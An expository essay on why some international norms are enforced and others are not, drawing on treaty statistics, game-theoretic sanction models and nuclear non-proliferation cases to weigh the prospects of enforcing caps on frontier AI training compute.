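# What determines whether international norms on AI development are enforced

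## What enforcement of an international norm is, and what might predict it

An international norm is a shared standard of conduct for states or firms. Governments write some norms into treaties, such as the ban on chemical weapons, and leave others as declarations or voluntary commitments. They have agreed on many norms but punish violations of only a few. Responses range from trade sanctions to nothing, and the severity of a violation does not by itself explain the response. The response might also depend on whether a standing institution monitors conduct, how much the activity matters to national security, and whether states or private firms carry it out.

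The question has become practical for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Several groups of researchers have proposed agreements under which states would cap the compute, or processing power, that anyone may use to train a model. Much of their work concerns detection. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide such an agreement into its rules, an institution that penalises violations, and technical mechanisms such as chip tracking and on-site inspection, and they study only the technical mechanisms. But a state might break the cap openly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) acknowledges that its methods for catching covert violations do not prevent overt ones, and relies on diplomacy, economic sanctions and further enforcement for those. Finke (2026), in *International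 Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic. His working assumption is that signatories cannot switch off one another's data centres, that "only minor material factors" restrain the great powers, and that states would comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputation.

### Enforcement, compliance and monitoring

Enforcement is action by states or institutions to punish or stop a breach of a norm. Thompson (2009), in *The rational enforcement of international law*, limits the term to material penalties that states impose to induce compliance. Röben (2008), in *The Enforcement Authority of International Institutions*, includes any public action that aims to prevent or respond to a violation, even technical and financial aid that helps a government meet its obligations. A definition between the two is more useful for comparing cases. It would include public condemnation,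 which responds to the breach and reduces the violator's prestige, but not a grant for new equipment, which leaves the violator no worse off.

Compliance is whether actors follow a norm, and it can be widespread without any enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, largely accepted earlier researchers' finding that states comply well with regulatory treaties and that enforcement has had little to do with it, but objected to the inference that enforcement is unnecessary. States often comply because they wrote a treaty that requires little of them. Their compliance with it does not show what they would do under a treaty that required a real sacrifice, as a cap on frontier AI would.

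Institutional monitoring means that a standing body has the authority and ability to check conduct against the norm. Verification is the set of technical and legal procedures one party uses to confirm that another keeps its commitments, such as measurement by inspectors or satellite imaging. Neither is enforcement. Dai (2002) points out in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* that someone must detect a violation before anyone can punish it, but that the actor well placed to collect the information may have no power to act on it.

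Inside a country, police and courts have a duty to act on a breach of the law. No world authority has that duty towards states. The United Nations Security Council comes closest, because it can impose economic sanctions and authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. Röben sees the veto as both an obstacle and a sensible limit on a very broad power. Outside the Council, states and treaty bodies decide case by case whether to punish a breach. For this reason, sceptics have long argued that international law is not really law. In response, *Coercive Enforcement of International Law* (2012) cites the legal scholar Louis Henkin, who thought that states mostly comply out of a "culture of compliance" but that retaliation and sanctions by other states still play a crucial part.

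### How to measure the vigour of enforcement

Vigour has three parts: how often known breaches draw a response, how severe the response is, and how quickly it comes.

Enforcement ranges in severity from a statement by a government or treaty body that a breach has occurred to the use of military force. Loss of rights is more severe than a statement, and Röben gives several examples. The standing committee of CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, can curtail a country's right to trade in certain species. Under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, an Enforcement Branch gained the power to bar a country from emissions trading, and to demand deeper cuts in the next period from a country that had missed its emissions target. Material penalties are more severe than loss of rights, and include trade sanctions, compensation, and the suspension or early recall of a World Bank loan.

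Speed matters because a violator keeps the benefit of its breach until others respond. The Kyoto procedure gave the Enforcement Branch three weeks to decide whether a complaint deserved a full examination. Most responses have no such timetable, and a government that seeks an international organisation's approval before acting usually accepts a delay.

The response rate counts only known breaches, so that a failure to detect a breach is not mistaken for a failure to punish it. The rate can still mislead, because inspectors who report many trivial lapses increase the number of known breaches and make the rate look low. A more serious problem is that successful threats leave no record, since a state that expects certain punishment does not cheat. Thompson argues that the sanctions that do occur come from hard, messy cases in which threats have already failed, so a study of those sanctions alone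 will underrate how well sanctions work. A record with no punishments may therefore mean strong deterrence or general indifference. Widely known breaches that drew no response are better evidence of weak enforcement.

### Why a violator may expect to escape punishment

A small calculation separates the effect of detection from that of punishment. Suppose that a state would gain 10 from breaking a rule. Other states would detect the breach with probability 0.8. Having detected it, they would punish it with probability 0.3, and the punishment would cost the violator 30. Its expected loss is

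0.8 × 0.3 × 30 = 7.2,

which is less than 10, so a state that cares only about the average outcome cheats. Now let the inspectors become perfect. Detection rises to 1, the expected loss rises only to 9, and the state still cheats. Suppose instead that detection stays at 0.8 and the chance of punishment doubles to 0.6. The expected loss is then 14.4, and cheating no longer pays.

At the start of nuclear arms control, Ikle (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection will not deter a state unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He looked for those consequences in world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military steps that restore the position that country would have held without an agreement, and measures that go beyond restoring it.

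The result depends on the starting probabilities. Detection, at 0.8, has less room to improve than punishment, at 0.3. If the two were swapped, better inspection would help more. For frontier AI, either probability could be the lower one. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find computing facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and might miss smaller ones. Detection becomes harder as dangerous models need less compute. A large data centre is hard to hide, so the main doubt is whether anyone would act.

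More punishment is not always better. In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, Scott and Stephan (2004) cite some evidence from private contracts that coercive penalties weaken the parties' own willingness to keep an agreement, and explore whether outside enforcement could have the same effect on agreements between states. The calculation above does not include this effect.

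### Why nobody may be willing to punish

The probability of 0.3 in the example results from other governments' choices. Suppose a state would lose 4 by punishing the violator, for instance through lost trade, and gain 3 from restored compliance. That state would not punish. If five states would each gain 3, punishment by one of them would bring the group a total gain of 15 for a loss of 4, but each state does best if another does the punishing. Thompson calls this the sanctioners' dilemma.

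Thompson analyses enforcement as a game with three players: a potential violator, a powerful state that might impose sanctions, and a third state that represents the rest of the international community. If the powerful state ignores a breach, it suffers a loss, *v*. If it imposes sanctions, it incurs a material cost, *m*. The third state then supports or opposes the sanctions, and opposition adds a political cost, *p*, because other governments may see the sanctions as aggression rather than law enforcement. Working backwards from the last move, Thompson finds that when *v* is smaller than *m*, the powerful state does not impose sanctions, whatever the third state thinks. When *v* is larger than *m*, it imposes them if it expects support, but if it expects opposition, it does so only if *v* is larger than *m* + *p*. Sanctions then deter the violator only if they would harm it more than compliance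 would.

The third state compares two possible losses. The first, *u*, is the harm it would suffer at home and abroad for backing a policy that others may consider unlawful. The second, *z*, is the trade, aid or military help that the powerful state can withhold if the third state opposes the policy. The third state gives its support when *u* is smaller than *z*. When *u* is larger, the powerful state can still bargain for that support, provided that the political damage it avoids exceeds the difference between *u* and *z*.

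Suppose that *v* is 6, *m* is 4 and *p* is 3. If it faces opposition, the powerful state would lose 7 by imposing sanctions and 6 by staying out, so it stays out. If an international body establishes that the breach took place and the opposition ends, the loss from imposing sanctions falls to 4 and they become worthwhile. An institution with no power to punish can therefore change whether a state punishes.

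Thompson thinks that states escape the dilemma more often than its logic suggests. A very powerful state may gain so much from a stable rule that it bears the whole burden of enforcing it. Governments may also fear that one unpunished breach will invite others, want a reputation for toughness, or face pressure from domestic industries that the breach has hurt. Allies sometimes share the burden, as they did when the United States, with Security Council backing, led the reversal of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Thompson accepts that how often these conditions hold is an empirical question, and his essay does not measure it.

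### Monitoring, and who carries it out

Under that model, monitoring should predict enforcement. A standing body can settle what an ambiguous rule means and whether a particular act broke it. A state that submits its complaint to such a body also accepts scrutiny and delay, which makes a selfish motive less plausible. These effects make punishment politically easier, so states should respond to breaches of a closely monitored norm more often and more severely.

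The contrary prediction is that monitoring alone changes little, because it supplies proof of a breach without making governments more willing to act on it. *The politics of verification*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes a wide gap in arms control between what monitoring technology could do and what governments had the political will to do. The technology kept improving, while political relations could turn from détente to confrontation almost overnight. On this view, a better inspectorate produces better evidence of breaches, but it slows responses if governments wait for its report.

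According to Dai, the form monitoring takes depends on whether governments want to protect the victims of a breach and whether those victims can readily detect it. Victims can readily detect a breach only if they feel its effect and know who caused it.

| | Victims can readily detect a breach | Victims cannot readily detect a breach |
|---|---|---|
| **Governments protect the victims** | Victims detect it and their governments bring the complaint: world trade rules | A treaty organisation does the monitoring: International Monetary Fund lending, nuclear non-proliferation |
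| **Governments do not protect the victims, or do so only in part** | Victims and non-governmental organisations do the monitoring: human rights | Non-governmental organisations do most of the monitoring: many environmental treaties |

An exporter that loses a market to an illegal import barrier notices at once and knows which government to blame. Its own government usually wants to help, so the trade system can leave detection to companies and complaints to states. Victims of torture also know what happened and who did it, but the violator is often their own government, so human rights groups collect the evidence. Official reporting alone works poorly. Dai cites a 1992 United Nations survey in which nearly all of the 164 states in the major human rights conventions were late with at least one report.

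A secret weapons programme does no visible harm until it succeeds. The potential victims are other states, which have strong reasons to protect themselves but no easy way to detect the programme, so they fund inspectors. Overfishing and cross-border pollution are also hard to trace, but governments want both protection from foreign polluters and leniency for their own industries, so they keep treaty bodies short of money and authority. American government auditors surveyed seven environmental treaties and found that only 13 of 57 parties filed at least one report in 1990. Groups such as Greenpeace do some of the missing monitoring, but they choose their targets and do not check every country.

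Dai concludes that reformers cannot simply copy nuclear-style inspection into another field, because states will not sustain an inspectorate unless their interests favour it. A cap on training compute would resemble non-proliferation in one respect. A training run has no direct effects that other countries would notice, so its potential victims could not easily monitor it. It is less clear whether governments would fund a strong inspectorate, because a government that fears a rival's AI but also wants to shelter its own AI companies has mixed motives, as governments did in the environmental cases.

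This account makes any comparison of regimes harder. If states build strong monitoring where they already care about breaches, monitoring and punishment will occur together even if monitoring causes none of the punishment.

### Security stakes

National-security stakes are the degree to which an activity affects a state's military power or survival. They matter both to the state that breaks a norm and to the states that might punish it. For the other states, high stakes raise the loss from ignoring a violation. The state that would have gained 3 and lost 4 by punishing might now gain 8 and still lose only 4, so it acts. This leads to the prediction that states enforce security norms most vigorously.

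Higher stakes also raise the violator's gain. If breaking the rule is worth 40 to it, a penalty of 30 will not deter it, even if detection and punishment are certain. A well-armed violator can also retaliate, so a would-be punisher may be no more willing to act than when the stakes were lower. High stakes could therefore lead to frequent, severe punishment that does not restore compliance, or to no punishment if the violator is strong. The two sides may also fail to agree on inspections, since checks thorough enough to prove compliance may expose military secrets.

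Reputation is a weak substitute in such cases. Thompson takes this point from the legal scholar Andrew Guzman, who explains compliance mainly by reputation but expects reputation to fail when important security interests are at stake, or when a state's reputation is already so bad that it has little to lose. Reputation would therefore be a poor basis for Finke's AI agreement, which would depend mainly on it but cover a technology with obvious military value.

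Very high stakes may also prevent a norm from arising. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. Deeks (2023), writing about AI in national-security decisions, expects unilateral steps and cooperation in small groups to be far more likely than a regime modeled on the nuclear one. If both are right, existing security treaties are a biased sample because they cover weapons that states were willing to limit, and their record may make the prospects for AI look better than they are.

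### States and firms

State primacy is the degree to which states, rather than firms or individuals, carry out the regulated activity and decide on punishment. When it is high, responsibility is clear. A government that runs an illegal weapons plant cannot blame a contractor, and other governments know whom to confront. But they then have to coerce a sovereign state, which has the drawbacks that the sanctioners' dilemma describes.

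A government can fine a company under its jurisdiction, withdraw its licence or prosecute its managers without foreign support. Röben notes that international institutions generally leave action against private parties to states, which enforce the rules through their own law. On this reasoning, norms that bind firms should be enforced more quickly and regularly than norms that bind governments.

That holds only if the home government wants to act. A government that regards a company as a national asset may tolerate the breach, and other countries must then put pressure on the government itself. This is harder to justify, because the state can deny that it broke any rule. Companies build most frontier models, so the two predictions conflict for AI. The governments that can easily punish these companies under domestic law also have the most to lose by doing so.

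### Rival explanations

Enforcement may depend more on who violates a norm than on the norm itself. The simplest explanation of this kind is the enforcer's power over the violator. In Thompson's model, a much stronger state can punish a weaker one while losing almost nothing, so weak states should face sanctions for acts that great powers commit unpunished. The leading states in AI are hard to punish. Chatham House places the United States and China far ahead of all other countries, together spending more than the rest of the world combined, and sees their race as an obstacle to any institution for managing shared risks.

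Friendly relations with the target may matter as much. A government that punishes an ally risks losing trade, military bases, votes or its reputation as a reliable partner. If friendship explains enforcement, a government will respond differently to the same breach depending on who committed it, whatever inspectors have found.

Punishing a violation can hurt the punishing state more in some cases than in others, even when the targets are equally powerful and equally friendly. Sanctions on a country that supplies an essential mineral hurt the sanctioning state's own manufacturers, while a visa ban on a few officials does that state almost no harm. If this harm explains when states enforce norms, they should be more likely to replace severe penalties with ones that hurt them less than to stay silent.

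These explanations overlap with the three factors. Weapons programmes that attract sanctions involve high security stakes, are often under international inspection, and frequently belong to states much weaker than those imposing the sanctions. Any of these three facts could explain the sanctions. Statistical comparisons of many treaties can partly separate their effects. Individual cases help most when one factor changes and the others stay the same, as when inspectors prove breaches by two states but only the one without allies faces sanctions.

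## What statistical comparisons of treaties show

Researchers who compare many treaties have counted the punishments that treaties provide for, the sanctions that governments impose, and the results that treaties achieve. Their findings differ depending on which of these is counted. For example, security treaties seldom contain punishments, yet governments sanction some states that develop nuclear weapons or support terrorist groups.

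### Punishments written into treaties

In *What's Left Out and Why?*, Koremenos (2012) drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series. States have a strong reason to register treaties there because they cannot invoke unregistered ones before a United Nations body. The sample includes only agreements that involve at least two states and regulate conduct that others could in principle observe. One group of coders recorded the problem behind each agreement, such as a temptation to cheat, and a separate group recorded what the text contained. This kept coders from seeing a punishment clause and inferring that the temptation to cheat must have been strong.

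A third of the agreements, 77 in all, contain a punishment clause, but the share varies widely by subject.

| Issue area | Agreements | With a punishment clause | Predicted probability, no incentive to cheat | Predicted probability, strong incentive to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 103 | 47 (46%) | 45% | 80% |
| Human rights | 41 | 18 (44%) | 18% | 53% |
| Security | 47 | 8 (17%) | 14% | 46% |
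| Environment | 43 | 4 (9%) | 2% | 13% |

The last two columns follow from Koremenos's statistical model, which estimates how each feature of an agreement changes the probability of a punishment clause. They apply to a treaty among more than two states that has none of the other problems she coded.

Averaged over the four areas, a strong incentive to cheat makes an agreement 30 percentage points more likely to contain a clause, and a domestic commitment problem makes it 42 points more likely. A government has this problem when it wants to keep a rule now but may face pressure at home to break it later, so it accepts a penalty to bind itself and its successors. Agreements between only two states are about 20 points less likely to contain a clause, since either side can retaliate without consulting anyone.

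Koremenos also expected more punishment clauses where states cannot easily observe one another's conduct, because a heavier penalty can make up for a lower chance of detection. The estimated effect was 12 points, which could be due to chance. She thinks states deal with hard-to-observe conduct better by improving their information than by threatening punishment.

A treaty's subject matters even when the incentive to cheat is the same. Koremenos's explanation is that a penalty deters only if the other members will still want to impose it after a breach, and that economic penalties meet this condition more often. Members of the International Coffee Agreements devised penalties that remained in their interest to carry out. Punishing a government for abusing its own citizens burdens the punisher and brings it no material gain, which is the sanctioners' dilemma again. Under this explanation, human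 rights agreements should be the least likely to contain punishments, but they contain them almost as often as economic agreements do. Governments may find it easy to write penalties that they do not expect to impose.

The security figure is, if anything, too high. Koremenos counts a right to complain to the United Nations Security Council as a punishment clause, even though a complaint obliges nobody to act. The Biological Weapons Convention and the treaty that bans nuclear weapons from the sea bed both qualify on this basis.

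### Punishments left out of the text

Members may expect punishment even when an agreement has no clause providing for it. Koremenos distinguishes three reasons for leaving the clause out: the agreement may not need one, another provision may serve the same purpose, or the members may have tacitly agreed that punishment could follow and preferred to keep their options open. Her leading example of a tacit understanding is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state could gain a great deal by breaking it, and the consequences for others could be devastating, yet it has no punishment clause and, in her view, no substitute for one.

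To find such treaties systematically, she looked for agreements that lack a punishment clause even though her model puts the probability of one at 50% or more, and found fourteen. Half are human rights treaties, including the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the convention on discrimination against women. Only one, the Treaty on Collective Security, is a security treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is not among the fourteen, so it illustrates her theory but does not test it.

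A weakness of the method is that a wrong prediction may be an ordinary model error rather than a sign of a tacit understanding. Koremenos's model classifies 84.6% of the agreements correctly, while guessing that no agreement has a punishment clause would be right for 67%. Of the model's 36 errors, 14 are agreements without a predicted clause, so the other 22 must be agreements with a clause that the model did not predict. The 14 may therefore include some ordinary errors. Koremenos also gives another explanation for the human rights treaties, taken from the political scientist Beth Simmons, which is that foreign punishment matters less because citizens and campaign groups use the treaty to put pressure on their own government.

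For one of the fourteen, the convention against the financing of terrorism, punishment does come from outside the text. The convention has no punishment clause and doesn't mention the Security Council, but the Council later adopted Resolution 1373, which drew on the convention and in effect enforces it.

Koremenos then asked when states leave punishment unwritten. Her theory was that they do so when members differ greatly, because they may find it hard to agree on a fixed penalty and each may want the freedom to treat a friendly government leniently. She measured difference by the most dissimilar pair of members in each agreement. On a 100-point index of democracy, the average gap was 62 points in the fourteen agreements and 29 in the rest. On a seven-point index, the average gaps were 4.4 and 1.6 points. These differences are large, but they rest on eight or nine of the fourteen agreements,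 and a third democracy index showed no such relationship. The measure is also biased towards her theory, because a treaty open to every country will almost always include both a full democracy and a dictatorship. Voting patterns in the United Nations General Assembly showed no reliable difference between the two groups unless she stopped counting complaints to the Security Council as punishment.

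Agreements with large differences in power between members were somewhat more likely to leave punishment unwritten, and agreements that included the United States were somewhat less likely to do so, but neither result was statistically significant. With only fourteen cases, the test could have missed a real effect.

### Whom governments punish

The presence of a punishment clause in a treaty does not show whether anyone has carried it out. Erickson (2019), in *Punishing the violators?*, studied the sanctions themselves. Her data cover 22 countries that could impose sanctions, all among the thirty largest arms exporters, including the United States, Russia, China and the main European producers. Each observation pairs one of these countries with one possible target in one year. General economic sanctions applied in 7,532 of 54,555 observations between 1990 and 2005, or 13.8%. Arms embargoes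 applied in 7,407 of 86,106 observations between 1990 and 2010, or 8.6%.

Both totals include countries that broke no norm and count a ten-year sanction ten times, so neither percentage is the response rate needed to measure vigour. Comparing targets is more useful. States with severe human rights abuse, armed conflict, a nuclear weapons programme or links to terrorist organisations were sanctioned more often than others. For human rights, Erickson reached much the same result whether she used US State Department or Amnesty International reports. Sanctions were still infrequent relative to the number of breaches.

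Part of this gap exists because governments hold back when punishment would endanger a relationship that matters to them. Erickson draws this conclusion from data on each pair of countries, including trade, earlier arms sales and military alliances. When governments do punish such a partner, the measures tend to be mild. In the 1990s, political pressure at home led Germany to impose a few brief arms embargoes on Turkey, its NATO ally, over human rights violations.

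Erickson suggests that governments share a norm about enforcement itself, which she calls a metanorm, and that it excuses them from sacrificing an important relationship to punish a breach. On this view, leniency also keeps open the contacts through which governments can persuade one another. But a government protecting its exports or its alliance would behave the same way without such a norm, so records of sanctions cannot separate the two explanations. Separating them would require evidence of how third countries react when a government spares a friend, and whether they accept its reasons.

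Successful threats may also make governments look more lenient to their friends than they are. Suppose that ten allies of a powerful state each consider a forbidden weapons programme. Six depend on its trade, believe its warning and drop the idea. The other four go ahead because they correctly expect it to do nothing. A count of sanctions would record four breaches and no punishment, although the threat stopped six programmes. Erickson cites research on nuclear sanctions that found such an effect. The bias does not overturn her finding, since the four allies did escape punishment, but a low rate of sanctions against friends is weak evidence that friends face no risk of them.

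### Which treaties achieve their aims

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, combined earlier research on whether treaties work. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties with more than two members. Of these, 82 had results detailed enough for a joint statistical analysis, which covered 53 treaties.

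Treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security showed no measurable progress towards their aims. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman add that even for social and civil liberties outcomes, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade had two of the largest benefits: less child labour and easier migration to new member countries. The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful associations, including more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences when they ignore them.

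The method cannot measure how much trade or child labour changed. The original studies used different units, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. If a treaty raises trade by 2% and the standard error is 1%, the Z-statistic is 2. With four times as much data, the standard error falls to about 0.5%, and the same 2% effect produces a Z-statistic of 4. Trade researchers usually have long, detailed records, while researchers on human rights or security often do not. Part of the contrast between subjects may therefore come from the quality of the data, and some treaties may have had effects that the studies could not detect.

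Among treaties outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms were associated with greater effectiveness, but complaint, oversight and transparency mechanisms were not. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement mechanisms. In an interview for Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier described an enforcement mechanism as one that allows a court, committee or other legal authority to impose a specific consequence. Fines and expulsion from a treaty body are examples.

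The researchers' published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, already planned a comparison by enforcement mechanism, so they did not pick out this result after seeing the data. The planned category was broader, however, and included public naming and shaming as well as fines and legal penalties. Hoffman and colleagues conclude only that enforcement mechanisms have the "potential" to make treaties more effective. They compared existing treaties, whose penalties were not assigned at random.

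The timing of the effects is another reason for caution. Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, reports that studies measuring change from signature found the largest effects, those measuring from ratification found much smaller ones, and those measuring from entry into force found none. A committee can normally impose a penalty only once a treaty is in force, so if fear of the penalty were the main cause, the effect should have grown then. Governments may have changed their conduct early because they expected the penalty, or the negotiations may have changed their views before any penalty existed. Hoffman and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, which weakens the case that enforcement mechanisms produced the better results.

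### Help or punishment

These figures bear on an old dispute about why states break treaties. The managerial school, which dates to a 1993 article by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, holds that when governments fail to comply, it is mostly because they lack the means. It recommends money, training and advice instead of penalties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom counter that most treaties require too little to need enforcement.

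Few treaties seem to follow the managerial model. Koremenos found provisions for assistance in only 6 of her 234 agreements and punishment clauses in 77. Three of the six, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1994 coffee agreement and the convention against transnational organised crime, also provide for punishment, so even states that promised help did not always treat it as a replacement for penalties. As Koremenos notes, the count may miss aid that governments arrange outside the treaty. It also doesn't measure how well the negotiators' choices work.

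The link between temptation and punishment clauses gives some support to Downs and his co-authors. Negotiators who thought goodwill and assistance were enough would have no reason to add penalties where the incentive to cheat is strong, and that is where Koremenos finds them. The many ineffective treaties in the synthesis by Hoffman and colleagues also fit Downs's argument, since a state can comply perfectly with a treaty that requires no change. But the managerial school could attribute the same result to poor governments that tried to carry out these treaties and could not. Comparing treaties with and without assistance might settle the question, but assistance was not one of the four mechanisms that Hoffman and colleagues compared.

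Trade and finance treaties succeed even without a formal enforcement mechanism. This appears to count against the view that treaties need enforcement, but less so if members can punish violations themselves. A country that loses access to a market, for example, can close its own in return without a treaty clause or committee.

Erickson found that breaches of security norms were rare even though sanctions were infrequent, and she infers that something other than material punishment encourages compliance. States may comply because they are persuaded to, as the managerial school would expect, or because following the rules requires no sacrifice from most of them. Few countries, for example, want nuclear weapons enough to build them. None of these studies records why a particular state broke a rule, so they do not test the managerial account of the causes of non-compliance. They better support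 the narrower warning from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom that a high rate of compliance is poor evidence that a demanding norm would be followed without enforcement.

### How states' choices distort the comparison

Because governments choose which treaties to make and which of them should contain penalties, penalties can appear to work when they do nothing. In a hypothetical set of twenty treaties, ten are among governments committed to the treaty's aim and ten are among governments that are not. The committed governments achieve the aim in eight cases and the others in two. If all the committed governments accept penalties and the others refuse them, treaties with penalties succeed 80% of the time and treaties without them 20%, even if nobody would ever have imposed a penalty.

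The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Koremenos's results suggest that negotiators add punishment clauses to the agreements that members are most tempted to break. Such treaties would fail more often to begin with, so even a useful penalty might only make them as successful as easier ones. The association that Hoffman and colleagues found could therefore be too large or too small, and one cannot tell which from their data. Their finding that treaties from smaller negotiating forums did better has the same problem. Poirier suggests that a few countries may feel more accountable to one another, but also that they may have been like-minded from the start.

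Samples of treaties on any subject, including security, leave out the ones that governments refused to make, which would often have had the most demanding terms.

### Monitoring, security stakes and state primacy in the data

Of the three factors, institutional monitoring has come closest to being tested directly. The oversight and transparency mechanisms that Hoffman and colleagues examined had no association with better results outside trade and finance, which is evidence against the idea that inspection alone makes a treaty effective. Their synthesis measured the results of treaties, not the response to known breaches, so it doesn't show whether inspection makes governments more willing to punish. Koremenos's dataset records monitoring provisions, but her model of punishment clauses leaves them out. Erickson compares breaches of different norms, but her main results do not concern the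 strength of the inspectorate behind each norm.

The data contain only a rough measure of national-security stakes, the subject of the treaty. Security agreements contain fewer punishment clauses than economic ones, even when the incentive to cheat is the same. This seems to contradict the prediction that states enforce security norms most vigorously, but that prediction is about punishment in practice, which a count of clauses may miss, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows. Erickson studies punishment in practice, but only for security norms, broadly defined, so she cannot say whether governments enforce them more vigorously than rules on trade or pollution. She finds strong support for a rival explanation, that enforcement depends on the relationship between the punisher and the target.

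None of the three studies measures state primacy. Koremenos's agreements all have states as members, and Erickson's targets are countries. The gap between 46% and 17% has several possible explanations. Trade treaties usually affect private companies and arms treaties usually restrain governments, so states may prescribe punishment more readily where firms carry out the activity. But the two groups also differ in their security stakes, in how easily a victim notices a breach and in how much punishing a breach harms the punisher. Koremenos's sample includes no voluntary commitments by companies, which make up much of the current rules for frontier AI.

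## Nuclear non-proliferation

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no penalty clause, but suspected breaches of it have led to trade embargoes, bombing and an invasion. Governments have also offered one violator fuel and reactors, and responded to another with only a statement of concern. The same treaty applied in every case, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which some researchers propose as a model for AI, checked compliance each time. The responses therefore differed mostly because of factors other than the norm itself.

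### The bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, they gain access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty sets no deadline for this, and no inspectorate checks whether the five keep their promise.

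A member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, so their weapons programmes do not break the treaty.

### From inspection to punishment

Each member without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and declare its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. Inspectors check the declaration by accounting for the material, much as an auditor checks a bank's cash. Over any period,

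material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

A plant that begins with 100 kg of nuclear material, receives 40 kg, ships 35 kg and ends with 103 kg has 2 kg unaccounted for. Someone may have taken it, or the measurements may be slightly wrong. To decide which discrepancies matter, the agency compares them with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear device. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could lose 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, within its margin of error. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras.

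Nuclear material accounting covers only what a state has declared. After inspectors discovered undeclared work in Iraq in 1991, the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol in 1997, a voluntary supplement to the safeguards agreement. The political scientist Kaplow explains in *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations* that states accepting the protocol must declare nuclear facilities and open them to inspectors, even if they contain no nuclear material. The protocol also allows wider environmental sampling, which can reveal traces of undeclared material.

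Kaplow's figures also show that states often brought their safeguards agreements into force late and seldom faced consequences for it. The treaty gives members 18 months, but the average delay is nearly ten years, and in 1995 only 55% of members had a comprehensive agreement in force. Most of the late states had little or no nuclear material, so other governments had little to fear from them.

Inspectors report to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the agency cannot punish anyone itself. If the Board finds a state in non-compliance, the agency's statute requires it to report the state to the United Nations Security Council. But the Board has considerable discretion over what counts as reportable non-compliance and when to report it, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The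 Security Council* (2026). The Council can punish a state only if at least nine of its fifteen members vote in favor and none vetoes. The five members with a veto are also the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, so each can block punishment of itself or of a state it wants to protect.

### Iraq, North Korea and South Korea

Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared sites, but they found its large secret enrichment programme only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA Board declared Iraq in non-compliance that July. The UN Security Council had already made ending Iraq's weapons programmes a condition of the ceasefire, and it kept the trade embargo it had imposed after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Inspectors with exceptional powers dismantled the nuclear programme during the 1990s. Enforcement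 was severe and fast, but much of it was a response to the invasion.

In March 2003, inspectors who had returned to Iraq told the UN Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded later that month and cited weapons of mass destruction as a main reason. American investigators afterwards concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. In this case, Iraq was punished even though close monitoring had produced no proof of a breach.

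North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but had no safeguards agreement in force until 1992. Inspectors' samples then suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. It refused access to two suspected waste sites and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. The Board reported it to the Security Council in April. The Council only called on it to comply, and China abstained even on that. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June. In 1994, the United States considered bombing the reactor complex at Yongbyon, but North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul in response. Washington instead agreed to supply fuel oil and arrange for two civilian reactors in return for a freeze on plutonium production. That deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of having a secret uranium programme. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested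 a weapon in October 2006. The Council imposed broad sanctions only after that test, thirteen years after the Board first reported North Korea.

South Korea told the IAEA in 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium in 2000 and separated plutonium in the early 1980s. Some of the uranium reached 77% enrichment, not far below weapons grade, but the experiments produced only about 0.2 grams of enriched uranium and less than a gram of plutonium. The government said the scientists had acted without its authorisation. The IAEA's Board of Governors expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance, noting the small quantities and South Korea's cooperation.

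### Iran before 2025

An exiled opposition group revealed secret Iranian nuclear sites in 2002, and inspectors then found that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations. Britain, France and Germany wanted to negotiate, so the IAEA Board of Governors waited until 2005 to find Iran in non-compliance. The Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006. Russia and China voted for that referral and for the sanctions the Council imposed from December 2006. The United States and the European Union later added their own oil and banking restrictions.

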